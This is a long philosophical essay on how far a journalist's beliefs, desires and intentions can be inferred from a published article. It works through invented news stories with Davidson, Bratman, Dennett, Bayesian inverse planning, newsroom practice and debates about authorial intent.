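# Whether a journalist's beliefs and desires can be inferred from a published article

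## What would be inferred, and from what kind of text

Readers infer a journalist's beliefs and desires from an article when they decide that a reporter dislikes the mayor. Libel juries do it when they ask whether an editor knew a sentence was false, historians do it with dead correspondents, and researchers have recently built software that tries to do it for large numbers of articles. But "what the writer thought" can mean several different things, and an article may be enough to establish one of them and not the others.

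Take an invented report from an invented city paper:

> Council shuts library in city's poorest district
>
> By Dana Reyes
>
> The Marlow city council voted 5–4 on Tuesday to close the Eastgate branch library, which has served the city's poorest district for 61 years. The closure will save $410,000 a year, according to the finance office. Ruth Ames, who voted against it, called the decision "a tax on children with nowhere to go after school." Two members who voted for it did not return calls. In March the council approved $2.1 million to refurbish its own chamber.

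A reader might come away with any of five claims:

1. The article's expressed position, meaning the attitude its wording takes towards its subject, is against the closure.
2. Reyes meant readers to accept that the council had put its own comfort ahead of poor children.
3. Reyes believed that herself.
4. Reyes wanted the council to reverse the vote.
5. Reyes has a lasting outlook, friendly to public spending and suspicious of officials, which would show in her other work.

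The claim about expressed position needs only the text and some familiarity with news stories. A report of a library vote doesn't have to mention the council chamber, so a sentence about the chamber can be evidence of the article's position, and readers who disagree about the tone can cite sentences to support their readings. The claim about what Reyes meant readers to accept also requires knowing that she chose that sentence and foresaw how it would come across. The claim about her belief further requires that she was sincere, since people can make a case they don't hold. The claim about her desire requires still more, because someone who thinks the council behaved badly may want the vote reversed, a front-page byline, or just to finish work and go home. A claim about her lasting outlook requires a pattern across many occasions and subjects, which one article can't show.

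None of these claims strictly entails the one before it. For example, Reyes could think the council selfish without intending to convey it. But a reader who has only the article usually has to infer the claims in roughly this order, and has to rule out more rival explanations at each step.

### Belief, desire, plan and intention

To believe something is to take it to be true, whether or not one says so. A desire is a state that disposes a person to act in ways they think will bring something about. A plan is the set of steps a person has settled on to satisfy a desire, given their beliefs. An intention is a commitment to carry out a plan, and this commitment guides what the person does. Reyes might believe that the refurbishment money could have kept the library open, desire that it stay open, and plan to put the two sums in one story before the next council meeting. She intends to do so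 once she is committed to that plan.

The usual starting point for how beliefs and desires fit together is a 1963 essay by the philosopher Donald Davidson, reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argued that when someone acts for a reason, the reason consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. He called the pair the primary reason and held that it causes the action. Pro attitudes include desires in the everyday sense, but also moral views, social conventions, traits that last a lifetime and "the most passing fancy that prompts a unique action". On this account, an article written for a reason might come from a settled conviction or from a passing impulse after a bad phone call.

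Three of Davidson's points make it harder to infer motives from a text. One is that a single action can be described in several ways, and a person's reason may explain it under one description but not another. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions, and the man's wish for light explains the flipping but not the alerting. Similarly, Reyes added a budget figure, embarrassed five council members and delighted Ruth Ames in a single act. A reader who concludes that she wanted to embarrass the council has chosen one of several descriptions and still needs evidence that she added the figure for that reason.

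We can also know a person's intention without knowing their reason for it. If James goes to church intending to please his mother, we still don't know whether he enjoys pleasing her or thinks it is his duty. Similarly, if Reyes honestly said she included the figure "for context", we still wouldn't know why she wanted to provide context.

A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action without acting for that reason. I think this is the most important point for any attempt to check such inferences. Suppose Reyes's diary shows that she loathes the council. She may still have written the story because a 5–4 vote to close a library is news.

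Davidson at first treated "intention" as little more than a way of redescribing an action by its reason. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, objected that people also settle on plans in advance, and that these plans coordinate what they do later, which ordinary desires don't. He distinguishes intentions from desires by whether they must be consistent. He can want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing he can't do both, and people would call him irrational only if he intended both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports a sharper version of this objection from his 1987 book, that even a person's strongest desire is not yet a commitment to act. An intention resists reconsideration, and further reasoning about means starts from it.

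Davidson came to accept part of this. In the introduction to his collected essays, he wrote that intending had turned out to be the hardest of the uses of "intention" to explain, and the one on which the others depend. The dispute continues, and Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the view that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs. If that is right, a reader who has correctly identified the relevant belief and desire has also identified the intention, but if Bratman is right, the reader still has to find out whether the writer had settled on anything. For example, Reyes may want the vote reversed and think her story could help, yet have no plan to reverse it.

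Even a result that someone brings about intentionally is an uncertain guide to what they intended. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, knowing that the machines are linked so that he can hit either target but never both. He tries for each and hits one. Bratman argues that he hit it intentionally but intended only to try. If he had intended to hit that target, by symmetry he would have intended to hit the other too, and he knew he couldn't hit both. A freelancer who offers one story to two rival editors, knowing that only one can run it, is in a similar position. Effects that a writer merely foresees are even less informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man paid to pump water into a house, who keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. On its account he poisons the household intentionally, though he neither intended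 nor desired the harm. Reyes surely knew that Wednesday would be a bad day for five council members, but that doesn't show that she wanted it to be.

### How an article gets made

Davidson and Bratman write about one agent doing one thing, but a news article often has several agents. The Boston Globe's *What is the difference between a reporter editor and columnist* explains that editors may assign the reporters, choose which events to cover, revise the copy, decide whether and where it runs, write the headline and pick the photograph. Sometimes the reporter named as covering an event did not write the story, but dictated the material by telephone to a colleague in the newsroom. Sources also shape the text. Reyes got the line about a tax on children from a source, and two council members left a gap in her story by not calling back.

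House rules limit what a reporter may include. In *Back to basics, Newsroom 101*, the Rio Rancho Observer, a small New Mexico paper, tells readers that its staff try to keep their political views out of the news. Where reporters follow such a rule, a neutral article is weak evidence that its writer is neutral, because a partisan would also have written it that way. A position expressed in a column is a much better guide to its writer's beliefs than one expressed in a news report, because a columnist, as the Globe describes the role, gives opinions that are usually his or her own.

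A reporter may not have written the headline on their article, though readers often judge them by it. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, every print journalist says "I don't write the headlines" at least once, and reporters rarely see them beforehand. The Observer mentions a reporter elsewhere who "took a lot of heat" for a tasteless headline he had nothing to do with. But practice varies and has changed. *Is this a good headline?*, by a staff writer at The Day, explains that reporters there now suggest headlines for stories posted online during the day, and that the editor often leaves them alone. *The anatomy of an NPR headline* (Castillo, 2025) describes how reporters at NPR, the American public radio network, draft a headline and settle it with their editor, with a further editorial review before publication.

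Senior editors may not have chosen the words either. In August 2019 The New York Times ran a front-page headline on President Trump's response to two mass shootings that "deeply embarrassed the paper", according to Arkansas Business' *An Ex-Insider's Look at a Bad NYT Headline*, and led many readers to cancel their subscriptions. The executive editor, Dean Baquet, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the paper's top editors no longer wrote or approved front-page headlines before they went to press. He and others rewrote this one for the second edition. Anyone who inferred the leadership's view of Trump from the first edition was relying on a headline the leadership had not approved.

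Journalists report a fair amount of control over their articles, so an article still partly reflects its author's choices. The latest Worlds of Journalism survey asked journalists how free they were to select stories and to decide which aspects to emphasise. It drew on over 32,000 journalists in 75 countries, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Report of the Global Research Study "Worlds of Journalism"*. On a scale where 3 means "some freedom" and 4 "a great deal", *Editorial Autonomy and Media Freedom*, by Tandoc, Badr and colleagues, reports averages of 3.72 for selecting stories and 3.78 for choosing emphasis. The averages were 3.96 and 4.05 in the United States, 3.02 and 3.11 in China, and 2.25 and 2.68 in Yemen. In Britain, the Reuters Institute found that 63% of journalists reported good autonomy in choosing stories and 67% in choosing angles. The influences they felt most came from within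 journalism, with 26% calling ethics extremely influential and 22% calling senior editors extremely influential.

These answers describe how free journalists feel, and the Worlds of Journalism Study's *WJS3 Methodology* cautions that recollections and perceptions may not match objective reality. A reporter may also be too used to an editor's preferences to notice them as a constraint. Still, the surveys support treating emphasis as partly the reporter's own choice in many countries, though much less so in some.

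In some newsrooms, software writes some of the text. *UK journalists in the 2020s*, based on a 2023 survey, found that 33% of respondents at news agencies worked in newsrooms that used automated text production, though only 66 agency journalists answered. Across all types of outlet, 55% of journalists in newsrooms with such automation felt free to select their stories, compared with 67% in newsrooms without it. The survey can't show that automation caused the difference.

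"Why did Reyes write this?" often has to be split into several questions before anyone can answer it. Different people may have assigned the story, chosen the quotation, put the chamber last and written "poorest district" into the headline. Each choice had its own reason, and the byline names only one of the people who might have made it.

### Perceived and actual intent

Perceived intent is the intention that readers attribute to a writer, as distinct from the writer's actual intent. Readers can agree almost perfectly about perceived intent and still be wrong about what the writer intended. They may be describing the implied author, the writer as a reader pictures them from the text alone.

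One complaint that Castillo collected shows how the position an article expresses can differ from what the journalist believes or wants. A listener asked NPR to stop being so "neutral" after it reported, under a bland headline, that Arlington National Cemetery had stopped highlighting some historical figures on its website. He took the wording for a policy of neutrality. Castillo explains that the headline came from a radio rundown, where headlines are usually basic, and that nobody wrote a stronger one because NPR never built the item into a larger digital story. Another reader accused NPR of "sanewashing" Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the Public Editor's office agreed that both the story and the headline were too soft. That reader was right about the position the story expressed, but the office's finding doesn't establish why the story was soft.

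*Independent or a political pawn?* (Obermaier et al., 2021) points out that researchers know much more about how journalists see the pressures on them than about how audiences see those pressures. Whose perception is recorded also matters in datasets of "intent". For *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024), annotators compared sentences from successive versions of news articles and labelled the intention behind each change. The earlier version is evidence of what somebody altered, but the label records only the intent an annotator perceived. *Seeing Through Deception* (2025) avoids this problem by fixing the intent first. It specified a desired influence and a plan for achieving it, then generated 12,000 news items to match. The correct label is therefore known, but no journalist ever held the intention.

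For real articles, a check has to come from outside evidence, meaning evidence about the writer's mind that does not come from the article. The main kinds are:

- private letters, diaries and messages from the time, which are most useful when the writer had no motive to mislead the recipient;
- drafts, edit histories and assignment notes, which can show who added or cut a sentence but seldom why;
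- testimony from the writer, whether in court, in interviews or in memoirs, which addresses the question directly but often comes late and from someone with a reputation to protect;
- accounts from editors, colleagues and sources, who saw what the writer did and have interests of their own;
- records of what the writer knew and when, such as notebooks or a source's warning that a claim was false.

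Evidence about what a writer knew is mainly useful for inferring their beliefs. It can show that Reyes had read the budget, but not what she hoped to achieve by quoting it.

### Weighing an article as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to combine an article with everything else one knows. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equals the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, times the probability of the hypothesis beforehand, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence,

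P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

When two hypotheses compete it is easier to work with odds, because P(E) cancels:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the article is if one hypothesis about the writer is true than if its rival is. Estimating it requires asking how likely an opponent of the closure would be to write the article, and also how likely someone with no view would be to write it, which is easy to overlook.

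Some invented numbers show how much that matters. Suppose Reyes either thought the closure wrong or had no opinion, and start with even odds. A reporter who thought it wrong might file a story like this 60 times in 100. A reporter with no opinion might do so 40 times in 100, because any competent reporter quotes a dissenter and this paper's editors like a spending comparison. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so the probability that Reyes opposed the closure rises from 50% to 60%. That is a small increase for an article that reads as plainly hostile. If we learn that her editor inserted the sentence about the chamber, the ratio drops closer to 1.

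Now suppose we also find a text message that the journalist sent to a friend that night, saying "hope this sinks them". If an opponent would send such a message 20 times in 100 and an indifferent reporter once in 100, the ratio is 20. Multiplying that by the article's 1.5 gives odds of 30 to 1, or about 97%, that the journalist is an opponent, and nearly all of the increase comes from the message.

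Multiplying like this assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, given whichever hypothesis is true. The assumption is least secure for claims about lasting outlook, where the obvious way to get more evidence is to collect more articles. Ten stories that each favoured "Reyes leans towards public spending" by 1.5 to 1 would together favour it by about 58 to 1. But if the same city editor assigned and trimmed all ten, they are closer to a single piece of evidence about Reyes, and may be better evidence about the editor.

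## Explaining an article as a rational act

The likelihoods in the library example were guesses. To estimate real ones, a reader needs a theory of how beliefs and desires lead a person to write one thing and not another. The theory nearly everyone relies on is that people mostly do what makes sense given what they believe and want.

Take a second invented report, about an invented drug:

> Migraine drug linked to liver damage
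>
> By Paul Henning
>
> Researchers have linked a new migraine drug to liver damage in three patients, according to trial results published on Monday. All three recovered after they stopped taking it. The drug, Relvanine, halved the number of migraines among the 600 people who took it for a year.

Henning could have opened with the migraines. The story he wrote instead would be sensible for someone who thinks the drug is dangerous and wants to warn people, but also for someone who thinks the drug is fine and wants more readers. A reader therefore can't conclude that Henning wants to warn people just because that would explain the story.

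### The intentional stance

The best-known philosophical account of this kind of reasoning is by Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, who distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of nature, as a cook does who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner. The design stance assumes that a thing will work as its maker intended, so anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance predicts something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It has four steps, which apply to Henning, before he has written anything, as follows:

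1. Decide to treat Henning as a rational agent.
2. Work out what he ought to believe, given his situation. Dennett's rule is to attribute all the truths that bear on a person's interests and that their experience has made available. Henning covers health and has the trial results on his desk, so he knows about the three liver cases, the recoveries and the halved migraines.
3. Work out what he ought to want. Everyone gets the basic desires, such as comfort and the absence of pain, plus a desire for whatever they think will best serve their other ends. Henning presumably wants to keep his job, so he wants the story to be accurate, on time and read.
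4. Predict that he will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. He will write about the trial, mention the liver damage and get the numbers right.

We start by assuming that the journalist is perfectly rational, and relax that assumption where the facts require it. False beliefs need a special explanation. If Henning had reported 30 liver cases, for example, we would look for a misprint in the press release before concluding that he had misread it.

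The stance works better for broad predictions than for fine detail. A chess player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with any merit, and we can use the stance to identify those few without knowing which one the player will choose. Similarly, Dennett says, we can't predict a politician's exact words in a speech, though we may be confident that he will side with the unions against his party. In Henning's case, we can predict that the story will mention the liver damage, but not that the first sentence will. A reader who infers his motives from the order of his sentences is therefore relying on the kind of detail the stance is worst at predicting.

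Language also makes people sound more definite than they are. Dennett imagines a diner ordering baked beans and the waiter asking how many, when the diner doesn't want any particular number. He thinks something similar happens with beliefs, because we constantly have to put inexact convictions into exact words. Henning may have had no view on whether three liver cases mattered more than thousands of avoided migraines until he had to write the story's first sentence.

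A reader of a published article uses the stance in reverse, starting from the act and looking for beliefs and desires that would make it rational. This is riskier than prediction. Dennett points out that we could treat a lectern as a rational agent which believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but we already knew it would, and we chose the belief and desire to fit. A reader who decides that Henning wanted to frighten patients, based on the article that suggested the idea, does the same thing. The attribution gains support only when it correctly predicts something the reader didn't already know, such as that Henning will ignore a later study that clears the drug.

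### Is there a fact about what Henning believes?

Dennett also holds that to believe something is just to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. They would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements, by the broker or by other people, would have placed the same order.

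On this view, the pattern that makes it true that Henning thinks Relvanine dangerous runs through everything he does, including what he asks the manufacturer, what he tells his sister about her migraines and whether he would take the drug himself. Dennett borrows an analogy with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who points out that the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated decipherings will both fit it. A single article is like a very short coded message, because it is only a small part of what Henning does. Dennett thinks that with a person's whole conduct to go on, radically different interpretations that fit equally well are a negligible problem in practice.

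He does allow exceptions. When people contradict or deceive themselves, he says, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they hold. A reporter who warns his friends not to take a drug but keeps taking it himself may be an example.

Realists about belief reject this. They think a person either has a belief or doesn't, as with a virus, and observers can only make better or worse guesses. On their view, if you believe there is milk in the fridge, your brain is in a particular state, which a sufficiently advanced science could detect even if you kept quiet or lied. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a well-known version, in which beliefs are inner representations that are built from parts, much as sentences are, and that cause what we do. *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, by Fodor and Lepore, discusses Dennett's 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus among philosophers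 that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, though talk about them is "practically indispensable". A realist would answer that the talk is indispensable because it describes something real inside people.

If the realists are right, Henning could think the drug safe and never show it in his writing. But Dennett can also say that the article misrepresents Henning's belief, because the rest of his conduct outweighs it. The two sides disagree only if two interpretations fit equally well with everything Henning does and everything he would do in other circumstances. The realist then says that one of them is still true. Newspaper readers never have nearly that much evidence, so the dispute changes little for them. On either view, the article is evidence of what Henning believes but doesn't settle it.

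### Meaning and belief together

Readers have to interpret Henning's words before they can explain why he wrote them. His first sentence says that researchers have "linked" Relvanine to liver damage. If by "linked" he means "shown to cause", and he is sincere, he believes that the drug harms livers. If he means only that the two occurred together, he is expressing a much weaker belief. Readers would choose the weaker meaning if they already knew that he thought the trial inconclusive, or could work out his view of the trial if they already knew how he uses "linked". Without either piece of knowledge, they can't determine what he means or believes from the sentence alone.

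Davidson thought that all interpretation has this structure. He asked how someone could understand a speaker from scratch, a task he called radical interpretation. The interpreter may know which sentences the speaker holds true. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, so the interpreter has to work out both together. Davidson's solution was to keep belief roughly fixed. We assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, by our own standards, and look for meanings that make this so. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

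In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a variant of the principle of charity, the principle of humanity, under which we attribute to a speaker the beliefs and desires we would have in their circumstances. The two principles can give different answers when the circumstances would mislead anyone. Suppose the press release had wrongly said that the trial involved 60 patients, and Henning had written "a small trial". Charity favours a reading of "small" that makes him right about a trial of 600, while humanity allows that he was wrong, as most of us would be after trusting that press release. Humanity seems the better guide for journalists, because so much of what they believe comes from sources who may be mistaken or lying.

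Neither principle helps much with the beliefs that readers usually care about. Dennett also argues that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. His example is Democritus, who had an enormous number of ordinary true beliefs, such as which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals, even if everything he said about physics was false. Charity lets us attribute beliefs like these to Henning too. We can't use it to infer whether he thinks Relvanine is too dangerous to take, because sensible people could read the same results and disagree.

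Another weakness of the principle of humanity is that a reader who asks "what would I have to think to write this?" answers from their own experience. A hepatologist might say that only a worried person would lead with liver damage, while a news editor might say that anyone would.

### Inverse planning

Psychologists have turned the intentional stance into a formula and compared its results with people's judgments. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from mathematical models of planning, which take a goal and work out what an efficient agent would do. Inferring a goal from behaviour means running such a model backwards with Bayes' rule:

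P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the likelihood, and the second is the prior, the goal's probability beforehand. To allow for mistakes, the model assumes that an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is how well the action serves the goal, taking its drawbacks into account. An agent with a large β nearly always takes the best option. If β is zero, every option is equally likely, so the choice is no evidence about the goal.

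In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze and rated which of three marked places it was heading for. The best version of the model, which allowed the dot's goal to change along the way, had a correlation of 0.97 with their ratings. This is less impressive given that a crude rule, which took the dot's goal to be whatever it last moved towards, scored 0.96. The crude rule failed mainly on trials where the route so far mattered more than the latest step.

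In some of those trials the wall in the dot's way was solid, and in others it had a gap. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for the place the gap led to. When the wall was solid, they could infer much less from the same route, because the dot could not have gone through. By the same reasoning, Henning's opening sentence is evidence about his beliefs and desires only if he could have opened differently. If his editor demanded that he open with the liver damage, he had no such choice, and neither did the students in experiments on assigned essays about Fidel Castro.

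In another experiment, people saw a dot take an indirect route to its destination, then saw it do so again from other starting points. When it kept passing through the same spot, they came to expect it to go there next time too, and the effect was stronger when the detour was longer. A version of the model that allowed for intermediate goals closely matched their predictions, with a correlation of 0.96. This suggests a way to look for a lasting aim in a journalist's work. If Henning leads with harm under several editors, on pesticides and cars as well as drugs, and especially if he does so even when it takes extra work, chance and house style become poor explanations.

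The 2009 model infers only goals. It assumes that the dot knows the whole maze, so the dot can't have a false belief. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, removed that assumption and inferred beliefs and desires jointly. Put simply, the formula becomes:

P(belief, desire | act) ∝ P(act | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

In the opening example, Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. Perhaps he wanted a book and wrongly thought the library was open. Or he was almost sure it was closed, but needed the book so badly that he went anyway. A weaker belief that the library was open, combined with a stronger desire for the book, explains the same walk. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may have come to use the drop box.

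In one scenario from the experiment, a student looking for lunch walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that he had hoped for the Mexican truck, which does not appear in the scene. Across scenarios, the model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.90 for the student's desires and 0.76 for his beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggest that beliefs are harder to infer because actions show them less directly. For example, someone reaching for a glass clearly wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it.

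*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar difference across 73 scenarios, with correlations of 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A simple rule based on the direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but much worse on desires. The model also includes what the agent can see, so an observer can infer beliefs backwards from what someone did, or forwards from what they saw and already thought. Reasoning forwards is often the better way to infer a journalist's beliefs. Proof that Henning read the full trial report may be better evidence of what he believed than his article is.

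These correlations measure agreement between a model and people watching a cartoon. The student in the cartoon had no beliefs, so nobody could check whether the model or the viewers were right about him. The experiments help explain how people arrive at perceived intent, but they can't show how often perceived intent matches actual intent. Unlike someone walking to a food truck, a writer can state a belief outright, but he can also state one he doesn't hold.

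### The drug report worked through

Suppose that only three explanations of Henning's story are worth considering. All the numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks it dangerous, wants to warn | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Thinks it safe, wants readers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Thinks it safe, wants to inform | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

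Each posterior is the product in that row divided by the sum of the products, 0.32. (They add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

The story lowers the probability of the third explanation from 50% to 16%, because someone who thought the drug safe and only wanted to inform people would probably have opened with the migraines. But it doesn't settle whether Henning thinks the drug is dangerous. The probability that he does has nearly doubled, from 20% to 38%, but it is still more likely that he thinks it safe. A worried reporter and one who wants readers would write almost the same story, so the likelihood ratio between them is only 1.2.

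Several sets of beliefs and desires can explain the same article about equally well, a problem known as underdetermination. For example, Walter Duranty's 1933 report playing down the Soviet famine could have come from a reporter who was mistaken or from one who wanted to stay on good terms with Moscow.

A second piece of evidence can help a great deal, but how it helps depends on what it is evidence of. Suppose we learn that Henning advised his sister, who has migraines, to ask her doctor about Relvanine, and that he would do this 5 times in 100 if he thought the drug dangerous and 40 times in 100 if he thought it safe, whatever he wanted from the story. The posteriors become 0.07, 0.70 and 0.23, so we can now be fairly confident that he thinks the drug safe. But his advice doesn't help us tell whether he wanted readers or wanted to inform them, and the odds between those two explanations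 are still 3 to 1.

Now suppose that, instead of the advice to his sister, we find a message to his editor that says "liver first or nobody will click". Someone who wants readers might send that 40 times in 100, someone who wants to warn people 20 times (because they need readers too), and someone who only wants to inform 2 times. The probabilities are then 0.71 that Henning thinks the drug safe and wants readers, 0.28 that he wants to warn people, and 0.01 that he only wants to inform. He almost certainly wanted attention, but there is still better than a one in four chance that he thinks the drug dangerous. If we have both the advice and the message, the probability that he thinks it safe and wants readers rises to 94%.

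The result also depends on which explanations we consider. The table has no row for a reporter who thinks the drug dangerous but mainly wants readers, though such reporters surely exist. Suppose we split the first row's prior equally between this explanation and the original one, and give the new one a likelihood of 0.7. The probability that Henning thinks the drug dangerous rises only from 38% to 39%, but the probability that he wants to warn anyone drops from 38% to 18%. Leaving out an explanation can therefore distort our estimate of what a writer wanted, even when it barely changes our estimate of what he believed.

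The same method avoids the lectern problem by making predictions. Baker and colleagues predict an agent's next action by averaging over the possible goals, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For example, if regulators clear Relvanine next month, the probability that Henning reports it might be 40% if he wanted to warn people, 20% if he wanted readers and 90% if he only wanted to inform. Using the posteriors in the table, the overall probability that he reports it is about 38%. If he doesn't report it, the probability that he only wanted to inform falls from 16% to 3%.

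### Why behaviour alone is not enough

All these calculations assume that Henning chooses means that suit his ends. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) investigated what observers could learn without that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, records how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The resulting policy, π, specifies what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if p(R) = π.

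Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly, which in Henning's case would mean knowing everything he would ever write, say or do. They prove that even this rules out no reward function, because any R is compatible with a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. So Henning may want Relvanine banned, or want everyone to take it, or care only about trains, provided that he would act the same way whatever he wanted.

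The natural response is that these explanations are silly and that we should prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. But three absurd explanations need hardly anything more than that description:

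- Henning wants nothing and acts as he does anyway.
- In every situation, he wants to do exactly what he does, and he does it.
- In every situation, he wants to avoid exactly what he does, and he always picks the worst option by his own standards.

Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image that reverses both the planner and the reward function. If the explanation is that Henning wants to protect patients and is good at it, the mirror image is that he wants to harm them and is so reliably bad at it that he protects them. The two explanations are almost equally simple and predict the same behaviour, so we cannot use simplicity or further observation to tell them apart.

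Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones. A realistic account of someone's biases would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The results also require a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the preferred explanation was a single character. The mirror-image result doesn't depend on the unproven claim about complexity, and it is a serious problem by itself because it means simplicity can't distinguish a wish from its opposite.

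Observers of real people often face a less extreme version of the problem. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, and Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want to win his money and believe, based on the cards, that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he does have them. The call is rational under either explanation, even though the two desires are opposites. Seeing the steps of her reasoning could show which explanation is right, but only if we could tell which step was about the cards and which was about Bob. Watching her play when she knew his hand would help in practice, but we would still be assuming that she was playing sensibly.

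The proof also covers outside evidence about journalists, such as letters, drafts and messages, because these are behaviour too. To treat Henning's message about clicks as evidence that he wanted readers, we have to assume that people usually tell their editors things that further their aims.

So we also need an assumption about how people's desires relate to what they do, or about which desires they are likely to have. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. People regularly judge what others want and often agree, so they must already share some. Examples include the principles of charity and humanity, the intentional stance's starting assumption of rationality, and Baker and colleagues' β. Once we assume that Henning usually picks the better means to his ends, with occasional random slips, we can rule out the mirror image in which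 he always picks the worst one, and his choices are again evidence about his desires.

That assumption is too strong, however, because people's mistakes aren't random. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, a model that allows only for random mistakes will treat a repeated mistake as a preference. Many of journalists' habits could cause this error. Suppose that Henning's first editor taught him to open every medical story with the harm, and he still does so without thinking. Someone who assumes that each opening serves his aims will become more certain with every article that he wants to alarm people. Talking to the editor might correct the error.

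## The writer and the author that readers construct

Critics and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether readers of literature should care what a writer was thinking. Much of the dispute concerns how to judge or interpret a work, and someone curious about Reyes or Henning can mostly ignore that part. But some arguments concern whether a text can reveal its writer's mind at all, and those apply to journalists too.

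### Leaving the author out

Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) argue in *The Intentional Fallacy* that a poet's intention, meaning the design or plan in his mind, is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging whether a poem succeeds. They think it undesirable because we judge a poem as we judge a pudding or a machine, by whether it works. They also argue that it is unavailable. If the poet did what he was trying to do, the poem already shows what that was, but if he failed, the poem is not adequate evidence of his intention and the critic has to look elsewhere.

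They also divide the evidence a critic might use into three kinds. Internal evidence is public, and comes from the poem's wording, grammar, dictionaries and the rest of the literature in its language. External evidence is private, such as a letter about why the poet wrote the poem. Intermediate evidence concerns the special meanings a word had for the author or the author's circle, and they allow critics to use it in moderation. If everyone on Henning's desk uses "linked" to mean only that two things occur together, that usage is intermediate evidence, because it helps a reader understand his sentence but isn't in any dictionary.

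Wimsatt and Beardsley give an example of biography misleading a critic. In a stanza by John Donne, the "moving of th'earth" brings harm and fear. A critic who knew that Donne followed the new astronomy took this to mean the earth's motion around the sun. They reply that the earth's orbit is smooth and never stops, whereas Donne describes people working out what the movement "did and meant", as they would after an earthquake. Readers can make the same mistake about journalists. A reader who knows that Reyes once campaigned to save a library may see campaigning in her story even if it isn't there.

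In his 1967 essay *The Death of the Author*, the French critic Roland Barthes takes a sentence about femininity from a story by Balzac and asks whose opinion it is. The opinion might be Balzac's own, or it might come from received wisdom or the psychology of the period. Barthes says we can never know, because writing blends several voices that nobody can tell apart. He therefore rejects explaining a text by its author, a practice he thinks closes off other readings.

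### Putting the author back

The American critic E. D. Hirsch argued in 1967 that a text means what its author meant. Without the author's meaning as a standard, he argued, nothing makes one interpretation right and another wrong. He separated a text's meaning, which stays fixed, from its significance, which changes as later readers relate the text to their own concerns.

The philosopher Noël Carroll defended a similar view in 1992 by comparing reading to conversation. When we talk to people, we want to understand what they mean, and a brilliant interpretation they never intended would be a poor substitute. One of his examples is *Plan 9 from Outer Space*, a low-budget 1950s science fiction film. Carroll thinks its director, Ed Wood, tried and failed to make an ordinary film, so some critics are wrong to treat its blunders as a deliberate attack on Hollywood conventions.

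Hirsch and Noël Carroll are both actual intentionalists, who think a text's meaning depends on what the writer really intended. One objection is that nobody can make "glory" mean "a knock-down argument" just by intending it, as Humpty Dumpty tries to. Carroll's version avoids this objection because the writer's intention settles the meaning only if the words can have that meaning.

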